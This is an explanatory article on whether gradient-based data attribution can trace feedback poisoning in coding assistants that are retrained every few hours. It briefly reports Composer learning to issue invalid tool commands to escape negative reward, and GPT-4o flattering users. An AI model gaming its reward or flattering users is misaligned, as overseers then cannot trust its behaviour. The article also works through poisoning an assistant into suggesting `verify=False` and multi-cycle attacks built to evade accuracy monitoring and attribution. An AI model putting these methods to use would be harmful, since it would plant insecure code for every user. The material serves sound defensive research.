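# Can data attribution keep pace with continual retraining on user feedback?

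## What does it mean for attribution to keep pace with retraining?

Data attribution estimates how much each training record contributed to a given behaviour of a machine-learning model. Engineers use it to find mislabelled data, choose what to train on, and explain unexpected outputs. Most attribution methods assume that the model is trained once on a fixed dataset.

Some deployed models no longer fit that assumption. Their operators repeatedly retrain them on users' reactions, and because all users share one model, a few users can change what everyone gets. In feedback poisoning, an attacker deliberately gives feedback that will make retraining change the model in a way the attacker wants. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which collapsed within a day in 2016, is a familiar example of users setting out to corrupt a system. Attribution could expose such users if it identifies the right records in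 time. The deadline depends on whether the operator wants to stop a poisoned update from going out or clean up after one.

For example, a small coding assistant might suggest a line of code as a programmer types, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. An attacker uses several hundred accounts to accept every suggestion containing `verify=False`, a setting that makes a Python program skip checking a server's identity. The attacker wants the assistant to suggest that setting to everyone.

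### The update cycle

A checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The update cycle runs from collecting feedback on one deployed checkpoint to deploying the next. It begins with a log in which each record holds a prompt, the model's response and the user's reaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a plugin for an open-source coding assistant that reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when ten seconds pass without Tab or the user makes some other edit. Such a log doesn't record why a user pressed Tab, so an attacker's acceptance looks the same as an honest one.

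Next the operator turns reactions into rewards, numbers that training will try to raise. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward used at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its average reward is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only if users would accept it more than a quarter of the time. Other systems get rewards from a separate reward model instead of directly from users. In the setup that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert) describes, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer uses the scores to adjust the weights.

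Small choices at this stage can have large effects even without an attacker. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded interactions in which its Composer model issued an invalid tool command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded interactions never received a negative reward.

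In the third step, training, the optimizer makes rewarded responses more likely and penalised ones less likely. In the method Jain describes, the calculation is valid only for on-policy data, meaning data generated by the checkpoint being trained. After an update, the old log contains the previous model's responses, so the company has to deploy the new checkpoint and collect data again. It therefore always has a reason to shorten the cycle, which leaves less time for attribution.

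The operator evaluates the new checkpoint before deploying it. Cursor runs Composer through test suites to catch significant regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues. Evaluation catches only what the tests cover. A suite that measures whether code runs could easily pass a checkpoint that has started writing `verify=False` more often, because code with that setting usually runs.

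### Gradients and the two basic formulas

A gradient is a list with one number per weight. Each number gives the rate at which some quantity changes as that weight moves, and together they amount to an arrow: the direction and size of a weight change. A feedback record has such an arrow, the change that training on this record alone would make. In Jain's scheme it is

$$R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s,\theta),$$

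where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the state of the user's code, $a$ for the suggestion, $\pi(a \mid s,\theta)$ for the probability that the model makes that suggestion, and $R$ for the reward. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means "gradient with respect to the weights".

A behaviour also has an arrow once someone expresses it as a number, called the target function. For the coding assistant, this could be the average log-probability of `verify=False` over a set of ordinary prompts. The arrow is the function's gradient, the weight change that would raise this average fastest. Gradient-based attribution compares the record's arrow with the behaviour's by taking their dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive sum means that training on the record pushed the model towards the behaviour.

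The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the assistant has only three weights and the target's gradient is (2, −1, 1). The learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the weights in a given direction, is 0.01.

| Feedback record | Record's arrow | Dot product with (2, −1, 1) | Times 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker accepts `verify=False` | (1.5, −1.5, 0) | 3 + 1.5 + 0 = 4.5 | 0.045 |
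| Honest user rejects the same suggestion | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | −1 − 0.5 + 0 = −1.5 | −0.015 |
| Honest user accepts a line that formats a date | (1, 1, −1) | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the influence scores. A rise of 0.045 in log-probability would raise the chance of an insecure suggestion from 2.00% to about 2.09%. The attacker's acceptance has three times the effect of the honest rejection because the reward of 0.75 is three times the size of the penalty. Real training averages over large batches, so in a batch of 1,000 records each score is a thousandth as large, and the attacker needs many records to have a noticeable effect.

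Adding up such scores over a training run gives TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Here $z$ is the training record and $z'$ is the example whose outcome we want to explain. $L$ is the loss, which training reduces, $\theta_t$ are the weights at step $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that step. The sum runs over the steps that used $z$. If the loss on $z'$ is minus the log-probability of `verify=False`, a positive score means the record made the insecure suggestion more likely, as in the table.

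The formula assumes that the target changes in proportion to the distance moved, which is approximately true for small steps. Garima and colleagues checked this on a small digit-recognition network and found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss. But computing the exact sum requires the weights at every step, which means replaying the whole training run. Their practical version uses a few saved checkpoints instead, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this may reduce accuracy.

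The influence function is older. Statisticians developed it decades ago, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=-\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The finished weights are $\hat\theta$, and $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication yields a single number. $H$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives averaged over all training records. It describes how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, reduces the contribution of directions in which a change would sharply raise the loss on the other records. If the loss curved four times as sharply along the assistant's first weight as along the other two (4, 1 and 1, with no interaction between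 them), the attacker's 4.5 would fall to 2.25.

The minus sign in Koh and Liang's formula then makes the value −2.25. In their convention, a negative value means that giving the record more weight lowers the loss on $z'$. TracIn uses a positive value for this, so anyone who mixes the two conventions will blame the wrong users.

The Hessian also takes the most computation. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting it for $n$ records and $p$ weights takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, and with a million weights $p^3$ alone is $10^{18}$. They avoided this by approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient without writing out $H$.

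The two formulas measure different things, which matters for poisoning. An influence function estimates what would happen if one record were missing. Garima and colleagues object that when the training set contains near copies, deleting one may change nothing even though together they have a large effect. Hundreds of accounts accepting the same suggestion produce such copies. TracIn instead divides up the change that actually took place during training, so each copy keeps its share.

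Continual retraining causes problems for both influence functions and TracIn. Influence functions assume that the model's weights minimise the loss on a fixed dataset, which isn't true of a model halfway through a stream of updates. TracIn follows training step by step, but *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second route of influence that it misses, in which a record changes the model and the changed model generates the next batch of records. In the coding assistant, early poisoned records make `verify=False` appear more often, some honest programmers accept it out of habit, and their records reinforce the pattern. Those records would also get high influence scores. The scores don't measure intent, so somebody still has to look at the accounts behind high-scoring records.

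Hu and colleagues avoid the circularity by attributing only the change within a single round of collection and training to that round's records. They concede that the resulting scores can't be clearly interpreted as the effect of removing a record. They also compute the scores as if training used plain gradient descent, although most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each weight's step according to past gradients. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) proposes a version of the calculation for AdamW to remedy the dominant error in methods like TracIn. Its experiments cover supervised classification and language modelling, and it is an open question whether the results carry over to reinforcement learning.

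### Three places to run it

Screening means scoring records before deploying the update trained on them. An operator can do this between collecting the records and training on them. Hu and colleagues use the checkpoint that generated the data to compare each record's gradient with the target's gradient once, skipping the intermediate steps of training.

An operator can also score records during training, which computes gradients anyway. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that captures each record's gradient as an ordinary training loop produces it, including in reinforcement learning. The operator can use the gradients immediately to remove low-scoring records' contributions before the optimizer updates the weights, or save them to disk.

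The remaining option, on-demand tracing, is to run attribution only after a behavioural alarm, a signal from tests, monitoring or users that the model has changed for the worse. Tracing is faster with a gradient store, a database of compressed gradients computed in advance. *LoRIF* (2026), for instance, loads such gradients from fast storage when a query arrives.

These options differ in their target function as well as in how much compute they need. Before an alarm, the operator has to choose a target by guessing what an attacker might want. If a company screens for abusive language, the `verify=False` records will get unremarkable scores, however quickly it computes them. After an alarm, the operator can use the observed bad behaviour as the target, but by then users have the poisoned checkpoint.

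### Two deadlines

Screening is in time if

$$T_{\text{score}}+T_{\text{review}}\le T_{\text{slack}}$$

where $T_{\text{score}}$ is the time to compute the influence scores, $T_{\text{review}}$ the time to inspect the suspicious records and decide what to do with them, and $T_{\text{slack}}$ the time between data collection and deployment that this work can take up without delaying the update.

The slack depends on when scoring runs relative to training. Suppose collection closes at noon and the new checkpoint goes live at two, with training and evaluation taking the full two hours. If scoring has to finish before training starts, the slack is zero, and any screening delays deployment. If scoring runs on separate machines alongside training, the slack is two hours, but a result that arrives at 1:45 comes after poisoned records have already affected the new weights. The company must then retrain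 without those records or keep the old checkpoint for another cycle. Scoring inside the training run avoids that problem but leaves no time for a person to review anything.

Once a poisoned checkpoint is live, the quantity of interest is the exposure time, during which users are served that checkpoint:

$$T_{\text{exposure}}=T_{\text{alarm}}+T_{\text{decide}}+T_{\text{rollback}}$$

$T_{\text{alarm}}$ is the time from deployment to the alarm, $T_{\text{decide}}$ is the time from the alarm to the decision to act, and $T_{\text{rollback}}$ is the time taken to replace the bad checkpoint with an earlier one. This breakdown comes from the practice of running large internet services. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* defines time to detect as the time from the start of an incident's impact until an operator can see it. *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using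 SRE principles* (Taylor, 2019) treats shortening detection time and shortening mitigation time as separate goals, and recommends automatic rollbacks for services that need very high reliability.

The formula has no term for attribution because a trace adds to exposure time only if the operator waits for it before acting. If the alarm takes three hours, the decision half an hour and the rollback fifteen minutes, exposure lasts 3 hours 45 minutes. Waiting for a six-hour trace before acting raises it to 9 hours 45 minutes. The operator may have reason to wait if the poisoning could have begun several checkpoints ago, since the trace could show which checkpoint is clean. But running the failed test on older checkpoints would often identify a clean one sooner.

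A trace that finishes after the rollback is still useful, because the rollback restores the weights but leaves the attacker's accounts and records in place. If training resumes on the same feedback, the problem returns. In practice, on-demand tracing therefore has to finish by the time the operator wants to resume retraining.

Attribution must be accurate as well as fast. If it identifies the wrong records, the operator would delete honest feedback, perhaps suspend honest users, and retrain on the poison. But speed and accuracy conflict. When Liu and colleagues kept more of each gradient, their scores agreed better with the results of actual retraining but took longer to compute. An operator also can't simply adopt the most accurate method. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared existing methods on three kinds of task, including filtering toxic or biased data, and found that none was best on all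 three.

Reinforcement learning may be an especially hard case. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small language model and tried to trace it to the responsible rollouts, which are responses the model generated and then trained on. Ranking training steps by gradient size, with no target function, matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. Nautiyal warns that misidentifying the data that caused a behaviour "can misdirect mitigation".

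## How long does it take for malicious feedback to change a deployed model?

The time depends on how often the operator retrains and on how much feedback an attacker needs. Several companies have published retraining figures, but the evidence on attackers comes from experiments on small models, so applying it to a commercial product takes some guesswork.

### How often operators retrain

Cursor's Composer is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. Most of its tasks are short, so users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint in each training cycle. It can deploy a new checkpoint "as often as every five hours", though the average pace may be slower.

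Cursor hasn't published the exact reward, and its research lead, Federico Cassano, declined to discuss it in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. When Cursor compared checkpoints on live users, it measured how often Composer's edits stayed in the code (up 2.28%) and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up message (down 3.13%). The reward may well use similar signals. An attacker would have to guess, but an obvious first try is to keep the bad edit and not complain.

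Besides Jain's mathematical reason to wait for fresh data after every update, Jackson and colleagues give a practical one. The signal from users is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress even with fresh data. Older data would make training harder still and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Some of the noise comes from having only one rollout per user request, whereas in simulated training a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and the optimizer can compare the attempts.

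Cassano says that Cursor's processors sit idle for long stretches during this kind of training, and that the company is working to shorten the cycle. He expects to lengthen it again later, because Composer will take on longer tasks and users will take longer to judge the results. Copying the weights to the serving machines seems to take up little of the cycle. In Composer's simulated training, copying usually takes under a minute and swapping the weights takes about 30 seconds more, and Cassano says the live loop uses the same technology. Most of the five hours must therefore go to collecting feedback, training and testing. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes later changes to training but gives no new interval.

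The published interval is shorter for Cursor Tab, the company's completion model. In September 2025, Jain reported that rolling out a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. He gives no separate time for computing or testing the update, so the full cycle may be longer. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours on average.

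Recommendation systems were already updating faster than this in 2022. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a system at ByteDance that learns from clicks and likes as they arrive. Most of its weights are embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one user, one video or some other item. Every few minutes, the training machines send the recently changed embeddings to the machines that serve users. If 100,000 embeddings change in a minute, they take up about 400 megabytes, while the whole model takes up several terabytes. The remaining weights form a network that all predictions share, and ByteDance copies them to the serving machines only once a day.

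A campaign of fake clicks could therefore change how Monolith represents one video within minutes, affecting every user to whom the system might show that video. Changing how the system ranks videos in general would take at least until the next daily copy. Monolith's speed doesn't carry over directly to a language model, which has no separate entry for `verify=False` that an operator could update alone, since the weights that produce it also produce everything else.

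ByteDance had a reason to update its model this often. In a simulation on a week of advertising data, Liu and colleagues shortened the interval between updates from five hours to one hour and then to 30 minutes. The model's score for telling clicked adverts from ignored ones rose from 79.66 to 79.78 and then 79.80, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Most of this small gain came from the first cut, so at least on that dataset, an operator could have kept a one-hour interval with almost no loss. The team still concluded that the interval should be as short as possible.

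Chat models have followed a slower schedule. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, about one every ten weeks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before each launch, the company ran automated evaluations, had experts try the model, and tested it with a small share of users. The April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. OpenAI doesn't say how old those ratings were.

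Some operators train on what users write as well as on what they accept. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the completion model in Tencent's CodeBuddy on the code that users left in the file after editing. This gives an attacker more control than a rating does. An attacker who wants the model to suggest `verify=False` can type it in, and the pipeline may treat it as the correct answer. However, Tencent uses a second language model to filter out malicious patterns and hard-coded passwords, and it samples fewer of the edits to which its model assigns low probability. Dong and colleagues report monthly results over five months but not how often Tencent retrained.

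| System | Interval between updates | Feedback | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance Monolith (2022) | Minutes for embeddings, one day for the shared network | Clicks and likes | Liu and colleagues |
| Cursor Tab (2025) | 1.5 to 2 hours for rollout and data collection; training time not public | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Jain |
| Cursor Composer (2026) | Five hours at the fastest; average not public | Reactions to the agent's work; exact reward not public | Jackson and colleagues |
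| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (2024–25) | About ten weeks between major updates; age of the ratings not public | Thumbs up and down, among other signals | OpenAI |
| Tencent CodeBuddy (2026) | Not public | Code that users leave after editing | Dong and colleagues |

### How much feedback an attacker needs

Unlike Tencent's users, an attacker who can only rate answers can't reward a bad answer until the model produces it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) get around this by wording requests so that the model is about equally likely to give the bad answer or a good one. The attacker then rates the bad answer positively whenever it appears.

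An attacker does best when the model already gives the bad answer half the time, and the reason is easiest to see in the policy-gradient training that Cursor Tab uses. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the bad one with probability *p*. Rewarding the bad answer pushes the model towards it in proportion to 1 − *p*, so the push shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 1. But the attacker can reward the bad answer only when the model gives it, which happens in a fraction *p* of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half.

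Hillel and colleagues got the bad answer in 43% of attempts with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B. They used GPT-5 only to check this step and ran the poisoning experiments on the two smaller models, which have about seven billion weights each. The main results come from Zephyr.

In those experiments, the researchers mixed poisoned records with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and trained the model on the mixture. Most runs used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which trains a model on individual good or bad ratings. The clearest result concerns false financial news. The model had to choose between a true statement and a false one, and before poisoning it chose the false one 34% of the time. About 100 poisoned records raised that rate by a statistically significant amount. Even with 10,000 ordinary records for every 100 poisoned ones, the model chose the false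 statement 73% of the time.

The model's score on a short test of academic knowledge stayed about the same, so a test of that kind wouldn't reveal the poisoning.

Poisoned feedback changes a model's choice between two statements much more easily than its answers to open questions. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the false news or about an invented animal, the model went back to its original answers, even when 40% of 5,000 records were poisoned. In a preliminary experiment where half of 10,000 records were poisoned, it gave the poisoned answer 16% of the time, but few attackers could supply half of a product's feedback.

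Insecure code was the exception, and it is the case that matters for the coding assistant in the running example. Hillel and colleagues used the same setting as that example, `verify=False`. With 200 poisoned records out of 2,000, the model wrote `verify=False` in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding tasks. An attack that invents an animal has to override what the model has learned. For insecure code, they suggest that the model already learned the insecure version in its original training, so the attack only has to make the model more likely to write it.

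The training method also makes a large difference. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. When Hillel and colleagues switched from KTO to DPO, with the same poisoned answers about the invented animal, the model chose the false statement in 11% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. The multiple-choice figure under KTO was between 51% and 65%, so on these numbers DPO is far more resistant, at least at this scale, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. They didn't test on-policy reinforcement learning, which is the method Cursor uses.

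### Whether the number or the share matters

In the multiple-choice tests, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records and much less on the number of ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues explain that the gradients from poisoned records all push the weights the same way, while those from ordinary records push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them. If this held everywhere, a large product would be no safer than a small one.

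I​t may not hold for an operator that trains in very large batches. Take plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ records, of which $N_p$ are poisoned, and let $g$ be the gradient of each poisoned record. If the optimizer goes through the data once in batches of $b$ records, the poisoned records together move the weights by roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{N_p}{b}\,g.$$

The total $N$ doesn't appear, because more honest records only mean more steps. But if the optimizer averages all the records into one batch and takes a single step, the movement is

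$$\eta\,\frac{N_p}{N}\,g,$$

and twice as much honest feedback halves the attacker's effect. Cursor's need for large batches puts it closer to this second case. Operators often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, though, which gives the attacker some of the effect back.

A live product also collects honest users' reactions to the behaviour the attacker is promoting. If one in 10,000 of Tab's requests led to a suggestion containing `verify=False`, users would react to about 3,300 such suggestions in two hours. Under Jain's simplified reward, three rejections cancel one malicious acceptance. A hundred poisoned records would therefore matter little if most honest users rejected the setting, but if many accepted it without noticing, they would help the attacker.

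### Poison spread over several cycles

An attacker can spread an attack over several batches. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang et al., 2021) presents an attack whose early batches look harmless but prepare the model for a later batch, which can consist entirely of honest data.

The explanation uses the same dot product as TracIn. Let $V$ be a set of test examples and $B$ the latest training batch. After one small step of gradient descent, the loss on the test examples is approximately

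$$L(V,\theta_{\text{new}})\approx L(V,\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L(V,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(B,\theta).$$

An honest batch normally has a gradient similar to that of the test examples, so their dot product is positive and training on the batch lowers the test loss. But both gradients depend on the current weights $\theta$, so an attacker who can steer the weights may find values at which the same batch has a strongly negative dot product and damages the model. Pang and colleagues design each early batch to move the weights slightly closer to such values, with a gradient similar enough to that of honest data to maintain accuracy.

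In their most dramatic simulation, they trained a small image classifier normally for 20,000 steps, then on prepared data for 1,000 steps. Its accuracy was still 82.09%, but a single update on a clean batch then cut it to 27.66%. An ordinary attack, which put all its poison into one batch, only reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

In that simulation, the attacker worked under a cap on gradient size that Pang and colleagues use for federated learning, where participants submit weight changes directly. Users who give feedback can't do that. The paper's simulation of online learning, in which the attacker slightly alters the training images, is closer to user feedback, and the damage was smaller there. In the basic version, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points after a clean final batch. In the strongest variant, which used a poisoned final batch, it fell by about 11. This attacker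 still needs to compute gradients on the model and know which batch will come later, and Composer's users can do neither. Pang and colleagues also tested only image classifiers.

Still, the attack exposes a weakness in checking only the latest batch, whose contributors may all be honest. Attribution limited to that batch would make matters worse by blaming honest records, because they do have the harmful dot products. The earlier batches would have passed when they arrived because they kept accuracy steady. Going back one checkpoint wouldn't help either, as it would restore the weights that the attacker had prepared. The operator would need older checkpoints and a way to score records across several cycles.

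Pang and colleagues note that influence functions can help detect poisoned data, but that operators of real-time systems may monitor accuracy instead because it takes less computation. They designed their attack to evade accuracy monitoring.

Any user can carry out a much simpler version by adding a few bad records to every cycle. Suppose each cycle raises the log-probability of `verify=False` by as much as in the earlier example, so that the first update raises the rate of insecure suggestions from 2.00% to 2.09%. If the operator measures the rate on 1,000 test prompts, random variation is about 0.44 percentage points, so nobody would notice the increase. After twenty such updates, the rate is about 4.9%. The operator would miss every step by comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one, but would clearly see the change by comparing the latest checkpoint with one from twenty cycles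 ago.

### How many cycles 100 records take

The number of cycles that an attacker needs to deliver 100 poisoned records is

$$C=\left\lceil\frac{100}{a\,n\,q\,f}\right\rceil,$$

where $a$ is the number of accounts, $n$ the number of interactions per account in a cycle, $q$ the share of interactions in which the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and $f$ the share of logged interactions that the operator uses for training. The brackets mean rounding up.

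Dong and colleagues report that CodeBuddy's users average 273 completion requests a day. Over an eight-hour working day, that is about 34 an hour, or 68 in a two-hour cycle. The success rates in *LLM Hypnosis* suggest that $q$ is about one half. The rates of four tasks an hour for an agent such as Composer and ten rated answers a day for a chat model are unsourced assumptions. The estimates also assume that every interaction produces a usable reaction, that the accounts stay active through every cycle, and that the operator doesn't remove duplicates or limit how much one account can contribute.

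| System and assumptions | Poisoned records per account per cycle | One account | Fifty accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion model, two-hour cycle, all records used | 34 | 3 cycles (6 hours) | 1 cycle |
| Coding agent, five-hour cycle, all records used | 10 | 10 cycles (50 hours) | 1 cycle |
| Coding agent, five-hour cycle, 2% of records used | 0.2 | 500 cycles (about 15 weeks) | 10 cycles (50 hours) |
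| Chat model, ten-week cycle, all records used | 350 | 1 cycle | 1 cycle |

The 2% sampling rate in the third row is close to that of Tencent's main experiment, in which Dong and colleagues trained on 50,000 samples while their users made about 2.7 million requests in a single day. Random sampling at this rate increases the time one account needs to change the model from two days to more than three months, but fifty accounts still need only about two days.

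A slow update cycle doesn't protect against a small attacker, though it gives the operator much longer to look for poisoned ratings. One person could supply 100 of them to the chat model in about three weeks, well before the next update.

All of these figures assume that 100 poisoned records are enough however large the product is. Hillel and colleagues tested shares no lower than about one poisoned record in 100, whereas 100 records among Tab's 33 million requests would be one in 330,000. If the attacker needs one poisoned record for every 100 ordinary ones, an attack on Tab takes about 330,000 records per cycle, or nearly 10,000 accounts at 34 records each. Reaching that share takes far fewer accounts in a smaller population, and Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. For a completion model trained only on one company's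 500 programmers, the same calculation gives ten accounts.

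## Can the gradients be computed and stored in advance?

Computing a gradient for every feedback record is the slowest step in tracing. It doesn't depend on what went wrong, so computing and storing the gradients in advance shortens the wait after an alarm. *LoRIF* reports timings for scoring 232,585 training passages against 487 queries on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. EK-FAC took 20 hours because it recomputed the passages' gradients. Methods that read stored gradients took between 3 seconds and 5 minutes, but their scores were less accurate.

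### How a gradient store works

The operator first runs the model on each record and computes the record's gradient. The full gradients are too large to store. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) gives 62.4 GB as the size of one gradient of a 32-billion-weight model, so half a million records would need about 31 million GB.

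The operator therefore compresses the gradient, usually by random projection, also known as sketching. In the simplest version, the operator gives every weight a random plus or minus sign, adds up the gradient's entries with those signs, and stores only the total. Later the operator uses the same signs to total the target's gradient, then multiplies the two totals. In the earlier three-weight example, the attacker's record had the gradient (1.5, −1.5, 0) and the target had (2, −1, 1), so their dot product was 4.5.

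| Signs | Total for the record | Total for the target | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +, +, + | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| +, +, − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +, −, + | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| +, −, − | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Reversing all the signs in a row doesn't change the product, so these four rows cover every case. Each product is wrong, but their average is exactly 4.5 because the terms that pair different weights cancel. For a real model, the operator keeps thousands of totals per record, each with its own random signs. The number of totals is the projection dimension, $D$. The typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$, so halving it takes four times the storage.

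*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) derives a worst-case error bound for a closely related projection. With 100,000 records, 4,096 numbers per record and gradients scaled to length one, dot products should be off by no more than about 0.21. The typical error is around 0.016.

The operator saves the compressed gradients and, for influence functions, estimates the curvature matrix $H$ from them. A common approximation is

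$$H\approx G^{\top}G+\lambda I,$$

where $G$ has one row for each stored gradient, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small number that prevents division by values near zero. A direction in which many records have large gradients counts as steep, and multiplying by $H^{-1}$ reduces its weight.

After an alarm, the operator computes the gradient of the target function, compresses it with the same random signs, multiplies it by $H^{-1}$, and takes its dot product with every gradient in the store. The operator then inspects the records with the highest dot products. If the target is an average over 1,000 prompts, the operator can average the 1,000 gradients first and still make only one pass over the store.

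A large poisoning attack can lower the scores of its own records by changing the curvature estimate. If an attacker's accounts submit $N_p$ identical records with gradient $g$, they raise the estimated curvature along $g$. This divides each copy's score by $1+N_p\,g^{\top}A^{-1}g$, where $A$ is the curvature due to all other records. An operator could avoid this by estimating $H$ from older records that it trusts.

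Feedback also requires a different gradient from the one most experiments use. *LoRIF* and Heo and colleagues use the gradient of the ordinary loss on a text, which would be the same whether the user accepted `verify=False` or rejected it. In Jain's scheme the reward only multiplies the gradient, so an operator could store the reward and the gradient separately and combine them when a query arrives.

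### LoGra and TrackStar

Earlier projection methods treated a layer's gradient as one long list. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, the gradient of each of the largest layers has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45 million. A single random matrix that reduced this list to 1,024 numbers would have 46 billion entries. LoGra and TrackStar, both from 2024, instead keep the gradient as a table and multiply it by a small random matrix on each side. To produce a 32 × 32 table, which also holds 1,024 numbers, the two matrices need fewer than half a million entries in total. TrackStar also changes the curvature estimate and rescales the gradients, to trace facts to the texts from which the model learned them. Both methods save the whole 32 × 32 table for every record.

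### How LoRIF shrinks the store

A store of this kind grows with the number of records times $D$, and the processor has to load all of it for every batch of queries. In a timing test on GPT-2 small, LoGra took 211 seconds to answer 1,000 queries and spent about 96% of that time loading gradients.

*LoRIF* reduces the loading by storing a rank-$c$ factorisation of each table. At rank 1, it approximates each entry by the product of one number for its row and one for its column, and stores only those numbers. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces the degradation of a model's safety to its training data, uses this rank-1 format and stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. At rank $c$, each entry is approximated by a sum of $c$ such products, so a square table with $D$ entries requires $2c\sqrt{D}$ stored numbers instead of $D$.

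The approximation works because a layer's gradient is a sum of rank-1 matrices, one for each token, and those from the same text are similar. It is still crude. At rank 1, it preserves 31% to 39% of the projected gradients' squared size for OLMo-3-7B and 55% to 74% for Apertus-70B, a model ten times larger.

The curvature matrix is the other obstacle, because it has $D^2$ entries. For one layer of GPT-2 small at the largest projection tested, storing it would take more than 80 GB. *LoRIF* uses a truncated singular value decomposition to find the few directions in which the stored gradients vary most, and treats the curvature in all the others as constant. In the timing test, rank-1 storage alone cut the total time from 211 seconds to 11, and also truncating the curvature reduced it to 7.

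These savings reduce accuracy if $D$ stays the same. Accuracy is measured here by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, the researchers retrained GPT-2 small on 100 random halves of its data and checked how well the influence scores predicted the order of the results, with 1 for perfect agreement. LoGra scored 0.312, and rank-1 storage with the same projection scored 0.187.

But smaller records leave room for a larger $D$, which is a better use of the space than a larger $c$. Quadrupling $D$ only doubles the size of a rank-$c$ store, while quadrupling $c$ quadruples it and improves the scores less.

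Retraining larger models a hundred times would take too much compute, so the researchers used a tail-patch score for those. They trained the model for one more step on the highest-ranked records and measured how much the probability of the answer rose.

| Model, records and queries | Method | Store (GiB) | Time to answer the queries | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, 233,000 records, 487 queries | EK-FAC, no gradient store | 2.1 | 20 hours | LDS 0.394 |
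| | LoGra | 574.9 | 211 s | LDS 0.312 |
| | LoRIF, large store | 511.0 | 287 s | LDS 0.343 |
| | LoRIF, small store | 4.1 | 2.9 s | LDS 0.139 |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million records, 1,000 queries | LoGra | 1,638.6 | 782 s | Tail-patch 0.546% |
| | LoRIF, small store | 80.9 | 36 s | Tail-patch 0.495% |
| | LoRIF, large store | 647.4 | 470 s | Tail-patch 0.986% |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million records, 1,000 queries | LoGra | 1,815.1 | 1,088 s | Tail-patch 0.177% |
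| | LoRIF, small store | 333.7 | 223 s | Tail-patch 0.262% |
| | LoRIF, large store | 1,334.7 | 844 s | Tail-patch 0.391% |

For OLMo-3-7B, the larger store has a $D$ 64 times that of the smaller one, takes up eight times the space, and scores twice as high. The smallest stores give fast but inaccurate answers. On GPT-2 small, the 4.1 GiB store is about a third as accurate as EK-FAC. Dot products without curvature correction do even worse, at 0.058 for a store as large as LoGra's, so an operator who dropped the correction to avoid the problem with identical poisoned records would lose accuracy.

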